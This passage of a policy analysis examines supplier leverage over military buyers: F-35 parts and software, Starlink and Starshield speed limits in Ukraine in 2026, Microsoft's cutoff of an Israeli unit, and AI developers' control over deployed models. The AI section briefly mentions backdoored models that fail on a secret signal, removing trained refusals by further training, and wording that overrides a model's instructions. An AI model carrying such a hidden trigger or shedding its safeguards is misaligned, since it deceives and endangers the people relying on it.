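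His argument is strongest for a war with Russia. It applies less well if the dispute is with Washington itself, as in Denmark's quarrel over Greenland. The United States might threaten a cutoff in peacetime, when the Danish government would not urgently need American help but would still worry about the aircraft it had bought for the next 30 years. Other dependencies could also strengthen American leverage, because Washington could threaten to withdraw several kinds of support at once.

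A country can also run short of F-35 parts without any cutoff. Bronk thinks Russia is most likely to risk attacking Europe while American forces are tied up confronting China. The United States might then want to help its allies but need the available parts for its own aircraft. Trevithick and Rogoway report that American officials were already worried about shortages of spares in a major war. A larger stock of parts in Europe would help in this situation as well as in a political dispute.

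Buying a different fighter would remove only some of the dependence. *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, TGRT Haber's Turkish summary of a Japan Times article, reports Canada's interest in the Swedish Gripen and doubts about whether it could work with Canada's American systems and with NORAD, the air defense command Canada shares with the United States. According to the summary, fear of an F-35 kill switch returned in 2026 after SpaceX temporarily slowed Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine, although experts still knew of no firm evidence that one exists.

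### Tuinman's "jailbreak" remark

In February 2026 a Dutch radio interviewer asked Gijs Tuinman, the Netherlands' state secretary for defense, whether Europeans could change the F-35's software without American consent. Tuinman said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, meaning that users could bypass the manufacturer's software restrictions. He added that he should not say this and refused to explain. The translation in Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* shows that he was talking about a country that lost American support but still wanted to upgrade its aircraft.

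Tuinman also argued that the F-35 was better than other fighters even without updates. That may be true for air patrols, but it is less convincing for attacks on an enemy whose defenses keep changing. He added that the Americans needed Rolls-Royce engines from Britain. Pratt & Whitney, an American company, makes the engine for every F-35, but Rolls-Royce makes the lift system for the version that can land vertically. His example was therefore wrong, though his point about mutual dependence holds for that version.

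Security experts were skeptical about jailbreaking. Ken Munro of the security testing company Pen Test Partners pointed out that many people can study an iPhone and make money by finding its weaknesses, but independent researchers cannot buy an F-35. Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, reports these doubts and adds that a successful attempt would probably end an operator's access to future upgrades. Business Standard found nothing in Tuinman's remark to suggest that anyone had tried to jailbreak the aircraft.

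A Dutch team with complete control of the software would still need replacement parts, recent intelligence about enemy radars and a laboratory to test new mission data. Jailbreaking might make sense as a last resort for a government that the United States had already cut off, since it would have no future American upgrades to lose. But if a government still received American support, attempting a jailbreak could lead the United States to withdraw it.

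## Switching off or slowing a connected service

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership. Some ended up in Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometers away, where the thieves found that the combine harvesters would not start. A contact of the dealership told CNN that a remote lock had disabled the harvesters and that their GPS equipment showed where they were. He said the thieves had found people in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts if this failed.

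Nobody has shown that the F-35 contains a lock of this kind, but armies now use a lot of other equipment that stops working when someone else cuts off its connection.

### What remote disablement needs

To disable a machine from a distance, a supplier needs a path to it, such as a cellular modem or a satellite link, and commands that the machine will accept. Usually the supplier signs its commands with a secret cryptographic key, and the machine rejects any command without a valid signature. Anyone who can use the key can issue the same commands, including a hacker who steals it or a government that gives the company orders.

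A supplier can stop a machine by cutting off its connection only if the machine needs the supplier's reply to keep running. Some machines run until they receive an order to stop, so removing the antenna protects them from remote shutdown. Others need regular permission to continue, so removing the antenna eventually disables them. If each permission lasts 30 days, a cutoff takes effect between a few minutes and 30 days later, depending on when the machine last renewed its permission.

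A satellite internet service meets these conditions without any hidden code. The terminal is in constant contact with the operator's network and is useless without that connection, and the operator decides which accounts to serve. The buyer cannot restore the service by modifying the terminal, because the service also depends on satellites and the operator's computers.

### Ways to restrict a service

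The crudest restriction is a full shut-off, which in Ukraine would disconnect hospitals as well as artillery units. An operator can instead revoke particular accounts. LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2025) describes an American inspector general's report on 5,175 Starlink terminals that Ukraine received through USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The draft agreement barred military use, but USAID never set up a way to monitor such use. The inspector general recommended identifying terminals at high risk of misuse or theft and, if necessary, working with SpaceX to suspend them.

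An operator can also block every terminal that is not on an approved list. SpaceX introduced such a list in Ukraine in February 2026, after Russian forces fitted Starlink terminals to attack drones, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The Russians lost access, which CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* credits with helping Ukraine gain more than 150 square miles of territory.

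Geographic limits apply to every terminal in an area, whoever owns it. SpaceX divides its coverage into hexagonal cells and can serve one cell but not its neighbor. Advancing troops may therefore lose service when they enter a cell where the operator has switched it off to deny it to the enemy.

Throttling means restricting a service by speed, place or function while leaving it switched on. A speed restriction can apply to how fast data moves, but in Ukraine it has mostly applied to how fast the terminal itself moves. A network that knows a terminal's position can calculate its speed. A terminal that moves 3 kilometers in a minute, for example, is traveling at 180 km/h and is probably not on a truck.

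Along with its approved list, SpaceX made ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine restart if they exceeded 90 km/h for two minutes, TechRadar reports. (CBS News gives the limit as 70 km/h.) This let SpaceX stop attack drones without identifying each one. The limit hampered Russia's drones, while Ukraine kept its own fast drones connected through Starshield, which had no such limit.

### The Starshield limits of 2026

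Starshield has better security than Starlink but carries its data over the same satellites. According to CBS News, the Pentagon contracted for 500 Starshield terminals for Ukraine in 2023, then contracted in August 2024 to increase the number to 3,000. The US government is therefore the customer, and Ukraine uses the service with American permission. The terms of that permission are largely classified, according to UA.News' *US Congressman Himes may not support SpaceX funding* (2026).

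In early October 2026 President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. He blamed the attacks for high energy prices, which were hurting his party before the November elections. In Miami on 9 October, American negotiators told Ukrainian officials that the continuing strikes frustrated Washington.

On the night of 13 October, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when they moved faster than about 160 km/h (100 mph). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wrote on Telegram that the armed forces had received no warning and that several missions had failed as a result. The Insider quotes him as saying that the change could not be a coincidence.

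Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon refuses to probe Starlink, Starshield restrictions in Ukraine* puts the speed threshold for the restrictions at about 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the equipment. One Ukrainian corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h.

Trump said on 22 October that the problem was solved, but Ukrainian officials reported the next day that it was not. Full speed returned overnight, and on 24 October Ukraine's defense ministry said connections were stable above 400 km/h, according to The Indian Express (2026). The Wall Street Journal article *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, carried by Mint, reports that Trump had asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to restore the service after protests from American lawmakers and others.

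The limit came back about two weeks later, and Ukrainian drone units noticed it from 10 November. Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) quotes a 12 November post in which Zelenskyy wrote that his forces were recording "systematic speed restrictions" of 161 km/h along the entire front line and in occupied territory. Ukrainian military sources said that by 27 November the service worked normally over Ukrainian-controlled territory and the limit applied only over Russian-occupied land.

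The position was still roughly the same in early December. On 2 December Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that the system worked but that its speed remained limited. UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine* also reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said he had personally tested Starlink the evening before and found it operational. Both could be right, because a 161 km/h limit on how fast a terminal can move would not affect a stationary one.

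### Effects on drones

The limit mainly affected interceptor drones and mid-range strike drones, which need a satellite link while moving fast. It had little effect on headquarters with stationary terminals or on pilots of most short-range drones, which use radio or fiber-optic cable.

Interceptors chase the attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Russia's newer jet-powered models fly at about 330 to 600 km/h, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article. An interceptor that must stay below 161 km/h falls behind the slowest of them by almost 3 kilometers a minute. According to TechRadar, the Ukrainian air force in September put its success rate at over 90% for drones with propellers and roughly 60% for jets. The limit therefore weakened Ukraine's defenses against the drones they were already less able to stop.

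Some crews went back to older radio links. Denys Senik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said in November that units could intercept jet-powered drones only after the drones had entered Ukrainian-held territory. UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX* quotes him as saying that daily tests in different areas had given the same result for five days.

The limit's effect on deaths and injuries is much harder to establish. Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, wrote to Musk that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks while the October limit was in force. Their letter (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026) cites a news report of 1,600 bombs and 2,300 drones in a single week. Interceptor drones are not designed to stop bombs, and many of the attacking drones would have been slow enough to catch despite the limit. Zelenskyy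 said that some strikes got through because interceptors could not fly fast enough. This is plausible, but nobody has published a count of such strikes.

The strike drones had been attacking Russian supply lines 50 to 200 kilometers away. Stefan Korshak, a correspondent for the Kyiv Post, cited Ukrainian sources as saying that the drones had cut road deliveries of fuel by 60% and nearly stopped fuel trains. He said these drones normally flew at about twice the speed limit. A 150-kilometer flight at the limit would take about 56 minutes instead of 28, giving Russian air defenses twice as long to shoot the drone down.

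Korshak wrote that the limit shut down the campaign "effectively at the flip of a switch". But the pilots who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said they still hit vehicles, though they lost more drones on the way and needed more of them for each target. One called the effect "a gradual loss of efficiency". Dimko Zhluktenko, a drone pilot and analyst in the Ukrainian forces, put the losses from the October limit at tens of millions of dollars.

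Starshield did not guide the attacks on refineries, because neither it nor Starlink works over Russian territory. Beskrestnov also said the long-range drones flew at only 70 to 90 km/h. The limit therefore could not have prevented the attacks, and if somebody in Washington imposed it because of them, the purpose was to punish or pressure Ukraine.

### Who ordered the slowdown

Within two days of the first failures, Musk wrote on X that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that any limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. Reuters then reported that the order came from inside the White House. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slower, but the officials did not say who in the White House made the decision. A senior Ukrainian official also said Kyiv had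 been told it was a White House decision, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request. The White House would not say whether anyone else there had. Rubio later called reports of a White House order false.

On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown, and that he and Trump had discussed the matter before the decision and after it became public. The Straits Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. CBS News also reported that a decision by Musk led to the restrictions, that he had repeatedly asked officials what the president thought, and that the slowdown surprised some members of the administration.

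Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had issued any directive. Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." But Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Watchdog Tells Lawmakers It Won't Investigate Starlink Slowdowns To Ukraine* (2026).

Officials also disagreed in private. Hindustan Times' *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (2026) cites a CNN source who said SpaceX executives and defense officials had told some lawmakers that the White House gave the order. Other officials told CNN that Musk "went rogue".

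Some of these accounts are compatible. A White House official could have asked for a slowdown and Musk could have told his engineers to carry it out, in which case the Pentagon could truthfully say it had issued no directive. Reuters' message to Pentagon leaders is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon official who told CNN that Hegseth "had no idea it was happening". If Trump did ask Musk to restore the service, he evidently thought Musk could do it, whoever had wanted the limit.

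Musk partly changed his account on 24 October, writing that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and that SpaceX had closed this loophole the previous week, according to Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption*. Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms. Musk still said that the government controlled Starshield. A change aimed at Starlink might have affected Starshield by mistake, since they share satellites, but that would not explain why a similar limit returned in November.

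SpaceX told Ukraine's defense ministry that it had imposed no restrictions, and in mid-November it blamed technical issues, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. This is hard to believe, because Zelenskyy said that specialists had tested terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union without losing the connection, and an accidental fault would be unlikely to produce a limit of exactly 100 miles per hour that stopped at the front line. There may have been real faults as well, since pilots sometimes reached 125 miles per hour and sometimes lost the link at low speed.

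### What investigators have established

In October, nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether any official had ordered, approved or known in advance about the changes. He declined. According to The Pulse of NH's *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), he had first suggested that the senators ask the Pentagon's policy office, then passed on that office's answer that this was a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force. His refusal therefore does not show that nothing improper happened.

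By early December, no congressional inquiry had published a finding on who ordered the Starshield slowdown in Ukraine. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on 20 November after SpaceX gave his staff no substantive response. Himes (2026) argues that Starshield is a service the government has bought, and that its use of Starlink's satellites does not entitle SpaceX to change the service unilaterally. IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) notes that the relevant parts of the contract have not been verified.

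Senator Richard Blumenthal received a reply from SpaceX on 16 November but said it left key questions unanswered. He gave the company until 4 January 2027 to produce documents, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026).

Himes, who was due to become chairman of his committee in January, warned that it could not authorize money for government systems "that the government will not fully control". Congress can threaten SpaceX's income this way, but the American military relies on the company's satellites, so carrying out the threat would hurt the government too.

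### Starlink near Crimea and Kherson in 2022

The best-known story about Musk switching off Starlink is wrong in an important respect. In his biography of Musk, published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast of Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

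TGRT Haber's *Elon Musk’tan savaşın dengesini değiştiren emir* recounts Musk's reply that there had been no coverage in the area to turn off. He said he had received an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol and had refused because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea and that he had mistaken Musk's refusal that night for a new decision to cut them off.

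The naval drones would have failed whether Musk refused to extend coverage or withdrew it, but his responsibility differs between the two cases. Refusing to extend a service leaves the buyer with what it already had, while withdrawing coverage during an operation can strand people who planned around it. The buyer may not be able to tell which has happened, because it sees only that the connection has stopped.

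The evidence is stronger that Musk withdrew coverage farther north a little later. In *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation published by Mint, three people familiar with the order say he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets.

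A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed because of the blackout. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and Kherson, so the shutdown only delayed the counteroffensive. The sources believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. Four months before the report was published, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing."

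If the report is right, Musk was trying to limit what Ukraine could do and made no demand that Ukraine could meet in return for coverage. The public did not learn of the order for almost three years.

### The intelligence pause of March 2025

The United States publicly acknowledged withholding intelligence from Ukraine in March 2025. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on television on 5 March and said he expected it to end. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared it to hitting a mule with a piece of wood to get its attention. Ukraine knew that the United States was behind the pause and wanted it to negotiate, and it accepted the ceasefire proposal within a week.

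During the pause, Ukraine also lost access to an American government system, run by the satellite company Maxar, that it had been using to view commercial satellite images. Maxar suspended the Ukrainian accounts and confirmed on 7 March that the government had made the decision, which the government did not dispute. Maxar's satellites kept taking pictures, and other users could still log in.

The pause deprived Ukrainian commanders of information that helped them choose distant targets and prepare for missile attacks, but it did not stop any weapon from firing. Russia was driving Ukrainian troops out of the Russian region of Kursk that week, and some Ukrainian officers blamed the missing intelligence. But the troops were already in serious difficulty because Russian drones had been attacking the main supply road there for weeks.

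In October 2026, around the time of the Starshield limit, Ukraine also stopped receiving some American warnings of missile launches. CBS News reports at least two failures, on 13 and 18 October. Missiles that arrived without warning on 13 October killed six people and left about 600,000 without power. According to Ukrainian sources, American officials blamed bad weather. A Pentagon official said the policy on sharing intelligence had not changed.

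Zelenskyy had said that American officials threatened to withhold intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian energy sites. The failures looked to many Ukrainians like that threat being carried out, but there is no public proof of this. By 21 October, Zelenskyy was saying the warnings were working again.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

A company that cuts off a service may also know little about how its customer is using it. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review, which relied on its own business records because, it said, it did not look at customers' data.

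On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that Israel's defense ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the storage and AI subscriptions of a unit within the ministry. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity.

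By then the unit had apparently moved its recordings elsewhere. The Guardian's sources said the unit transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision would not harm the army's capabilities. He had reason to play down the damage, but the unit did have seven weeks between the report and the cutoff to prepare.

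Microsoft could disable the subscriptions immediately, but this gave it little leverage because data can be copied and other companies sell large amounts of storage. The unit could replace Microsoft far more easily than Ukraine could replace Starlink for its drones, since no other satellite network offered close to the same coverage. Moving to another cloud still takes work, because programs written for one company's AI services may not run on another's. The cutoff ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, as its employees and outside critics had demanded, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance itself.

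### How a lost connection differs from a shortage of parts

Losing Starshield at high speed disrupted missions on the first night, far sooner than a parts shortage would have. The harm C(T) in the condition for giving way, p × C(T) > V, was therefore already significant in a dispute that lasted days.

A speed limit also lets the supplier choose what the buyer loses. Britain could not withhold F-35 parts from Israel alone without leaving the shared pool, but whoever limited Starshield could hamper fast drones over occupied land while leaving hospitals and headquarters connected. A narrow restriction like this does less harm than a full shut-off, so C(T) is smaller. It also provokes less outrage and is easier to deny, so a supplier is more willing to use it and p is higher.

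A supplier can restore a connection within hours, but it can cut it again just as easily, as Ukraine found in November. A buyer that expects this will estimate a much higher q, the chance of a cutoff even if it complies, and will have less reason to concede. Restoring the connection also cannot undo all the harm done during the cutoff, such as the loss of drones or the deaths of people hit by a missile that arrived without warning.

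Uncertainty about who is responsible for a cutoff reduces leverage further. Suppose a cutoff harms a buyer by 100 units, and giving up the disputed conduct would harm it by 60. If the buyer knows that its supplier's government imposed the cutoff and would lift it in return, conceding is worthwhile. If there is an even chance that the company acted for its own reasons, conceding to the government has only a 50% chance of restoring the service. The expected benefit is then 50, less than the 60 the buyer would lose by conceding, so it should refuse.

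Ukraine was in roughly this position in October. Stopping the attacks on refineries might have satisfied Trump but not necessarily Musk, who objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink to kill people. Zelenskyy said his generals and ministers took the limit as a message from the American government. But the Ukrainian government spent the following days asking American officials who was behind it, and Ukraine's supporters in Congress helped restore the service.

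A supplier that only wants to stop the buyer from doing something has less need for the buyer to know who is responsible. The November limit made strikes over occupied territory harder whether or not Ukraine knew who had ordered it. Zelenskyy also objected that applying a limit only to that land amounted to partly recognizing it as not Ukrainian.

Ukrainian companies began designing around the limit. On 1 December Ptashka Drones unveiled a satellite-guided strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, slow enough to keep its connection unless someone lowers the limit again.

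## What an AI developer can change or withdraw after deployment

In 2026 two American AI developers gave very different accounts of how much control they keep over models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in February that it would supply models and run the safety systems around them itself, on terms set out in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could neither see how the military used it nor shut it down, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

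OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true, because a developer's control depends heavily on who operates the computers. The same control that lets a developer enforce safeguards also lets it interrupt the service. Each company also had a reason for its account. OpenAI wanted to persuade the public that it could prevent misuse, and Anthropic wanted to persuade a court that it could not interfere with military operations.

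### Three ways to deploy a model

Running a model requires its weights, software to process them and suitable computers. A customer can always stop using a model, so the table shows what others can do.

| | Hosted by the developer | In a government cloud the developer cannot enter | Weights on the customer's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else can stop it? | Developer | Cloud company | Nobody |
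| Who else can change it? | Developer | Cloud company, using versions from the developer | Nobody |
| Who else can see its use? | Developer, within any limits in the contract | Cloud company, to a limited extent | Nobody |
| Can the customer refuse an update? | Until the old version retires | Usually until the old version retires | Indefinitely |

The developer of a hosted model can revoke the customer's credentials, limit the number of requests or block certain subjects, and any of these changes can take effect immediately. Customers can often choose a dated version, such as GPT-5 as of 7 August 2025, so that a new release does not affect software they have already tested, but they can use that version only until the developer shuts it down.

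OpenAI's agreement lets it keep much of this control on a classified network. OpenAI will deploy its models only through a cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). It also runs and updates classifiers, separate programs that check for forbidden uses. An update could block a kind of request that the classifier allowed the day before, much as the Starshield limit hampered fast drones but left stationary terminals connected.

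OpenAI says classifiers will help it verify that nobody crosses its three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It has not said whose computers run the models, or whether it could shut the models down without the Pentagon's help.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract with the Pentagon if the government broke the terms. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even if the government later changes them. The published extracts only partly support this second claim. They identify the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but elsewhere they refer only to "applicable law". If the government relaxed a rule, the two sides could disagree about whether OpenAI had grounds to terminate.

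A developer has much less control over a model in a government cloud that it cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* explains how this works in Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud company offers models from many developers. The developer delivers its model, and AWS copies it into an account that AWS staff own and operate. The developer cannot enter that account, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' requests or the model's answers. The document describes Bedrock in general, and classified networks may differ in detail.

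Anthropic said in court that it could not alter Claude or cut off access once the model was on government systems, and S&P Global reports that a government lawyer did not dispute this. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on those systems without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. The government was worried that Anthropic might tamper with future updates.

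The cloud company gains much of the power that the developer gives up. It can disable an account, as Microsoft did to the Israeli unit, and it may be able to see some of what customers do with a model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated tools to look for breaches of its own rules or the developer's, and in limited circumstances it may store or review requests and answers. The cloud company can therefore enforce the developer's rules even where the developer cannot see how customers use the model.

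A customer that holds the weights can copy them and run them on computers kept off the internet, which the developer cannot reach. A license may still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to go to court to enforce it and might never learn of a breach. The customer has this freedom only if the files work without further help from the developer. If the developer encrypted the weights and supplied a new key every month, it could lock the customer out by withholding the next key, much as a manufacturer can remotely lock a connected machine.

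A customer's government can also forbid a model that the developer cannot withdraw. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Moonshot cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. But Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees' report recommends banning such models from federal systems and federal contract work.

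### Refusals trained in before delivery

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to make a nerve agent. This training changes the weights, so the model can refuse even on a computer with no network connection. Such a model resembles an export version of a fighter that cannot carry a particular bomb. The supplier cannot later threaten to take away a function that the buyer never had.

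OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before deployment. A military that finds unacceptable refusals during testing can ask for a different version or choose another developer before it builds anything around the model. Testing offers less protection against a classifier that the developer can change later.

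Testing a model is harder than checking whether an aircraft has a bomb rack, because a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one legitimate military request in 1,000. A test of 500 such requests, chosen at random, has about a 61% chance of finding no wrong refusals (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon's concern about unpredictability would remain even if the question of a real-time kill switch were set aside, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An unexpected refusal could ruin a mission, but it gives the developer leverage only if the developer can control when it happens. A developer could in principle train a model to fail when it receives a secret signal. A buyer would struggle to prove that no such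 signal existed, as with hidden code in the F-35.

Trained refusals are often easier to remove than missing hardware is to replace. Someone who holds the model's weights can often weaken or remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. A customer without access to the weights usually has to ask the developer to do it.

### What the developer goes on supplying

Users of an AI model want newer versions even though it does not wear out like an aircraft engine. Microsoft has made three GPT-5.6 models available in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US government customers. At the May hearing, Katsas said that the AI the military would need in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". He was exaggerating somewhat, but a developer can still refuse to deliver the next version to a government cloud, even if it has no access to that cloud.

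The developer does not have to make every security fix. Microsoft says it freezes the weights of each model in Azure Government at release and can then patch security faults in the surrounding software without affecting the model's answers. A military with its own computers and the right engineers could do similar work. Some faults are in the model itself. For instance, attackers may find wording that overrides its instructions. Fixing such faults may require retraining, which is much easier for the developer.

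A new version needs evaluation because it can do better overall but worse on a task the customer cares about. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to the old and new models and compare their answers, speed and cost before switching. Only the military can fully judge a model's answers about secret operations, but the developer knows more about how it trained the model and what went wrong in earlier tests. Losing the developer's advice would make evaluation slower and less reliable.

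OpenAI's agreement also provides for engineers with security clearances to help the government, and for cleared safety researchers to be involved. They can find out why a system gives poor answers and help connect it to military databases. If they left, the model would keep running, and the Pentagon would probably suffer less at first than Iran did when American technicians went home. But their departure could delay repairs and new projects for months. Their presence gives OpenAI another way to learn how the military uses its models.

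Integration, the work of connecting a model to other systems, includes writing software that selects documents for the model to read, limits which programs it may use and checks its answers. The customer or a contractor may own this software but have tuned it to the behavior of a single model. A developer that changes the model can then break software it neither wrote nor controls.

### How a model retires

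OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on its standard service for developers on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after releasing it. OpenAI announced the date on 11 June and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. After the shutdown, software that still sends requests to GPT-5, or to versions of it that customers have trained further, will stop getting answers.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using the model after the shutdown. It can withdraw specialized and preview models on shorter notice. On 5 November OpenAI announced that it would shut down a preview of its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model 88 days later. It recommends replacing the preview with the "most capable cyber model available to you", so a customer's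 next model depends on the access OpenAI has granted it.

Model retirement applies to all customers and is not normally an attempt to coerce any of them, but it limits how long a customer can refuse an update. Iran, by contrast, could fly its F-14s for as long as it could find parts, because nobody had set a date on which they would all stop working.

In Azure Government, Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after its launch on the commercial cloud. If the model reaches the government cloud six months later, customers there can use it for only 12 months. Microsoft makes the replacement available on the commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, but in the government cloud only about 30 days before. An agency that is not allowed to put its data on the commercial cloud therefore has about a month to test the replacement on real work.

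When Microsoft retires an AI model, it automatically moves some Azure Government customers to the replacement if it is available in the same region. Customers with reserved computing capacity must move themselves, or their requests will fail. Microsoft's clouds for secret and top-secret data may follow different rules.

A cloud company's shutdown dates for a model can differ from the developer's. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* says that the companies operating partner clouds set their own dates for Claude. But AWS follows OpenAI's schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. The next table compares OpenAI's shutdown dates with those Microsoft listed for Azure Government in June 2026, which Microsoft may since have changed.

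| Model | OpenAI's own service | Azure Government |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

On these dates, government customers would lose GPT-4o three and a half months before OpenAI's own customers did, but keep GPT-4.1 nine months longer. A cloud company that has a model's weights can evidently keep running it after the developer has stopped, if the agreement between them allows it.

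### How a frozen model ages

Suppose a developer stops sending new versions to a military but cannot disable the one it has already delivered. The model's abilities stay the same while newer models overtake it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. After 180 days, a model that led the field on the day of the cutoff would be behind by

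14 × 180 / 365 ≈ 7 points

The military could switch to an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for others to download. In May 2026 Epoch put the best of these about four months behind the leading models. At 14 points a year, four months is worth about 5 points. If the lag and the rate of progress both stay constant, the comparison looks like this:

| Days after the cutoff | Frozen model's gap | Newest open-weight model's gap |
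|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 5 points |
| 60 | 2 points | 5 points |
| 120 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 180 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 365 | 14 points | 5 points |

On this index, the military should keep its frozen model for about four months after the cutoff and then switch to an open-weight one. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so they match the frozen model when it reaches that age, however fast the field moves. If the frozen model was already three months old at the cutoff, they would match it after one month.

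If the developer of a hosted model cuts off access, the customer has no copy to keep using. The customer would go without a model until a replacement was working, and would then start about 5 points behind the leaders. If the military took six months to test and install an open-weight model it chose on the first day, that model would be ten months behind the leaders, or about 12 points, when it entered service.

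These points do not measure military usefulness. A model that summarizes reports well will still do so a year later, so a 7-point gap may not matter for that job. It could matter much more in cyber defense if an enemy uses newer models to find weaknesses that the frozen model misses. An F-35's mission data file ages in a similar way.

The points also leave out the cost of rebuilding software and retraining staff. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining people who rely on the old one takes far longer. A military might therefore keep an older model long after the index favors a change.

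### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a large commercial customer it had supplied for nearly four years. SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) accuses other companies owned by Elon Musk of having broken contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

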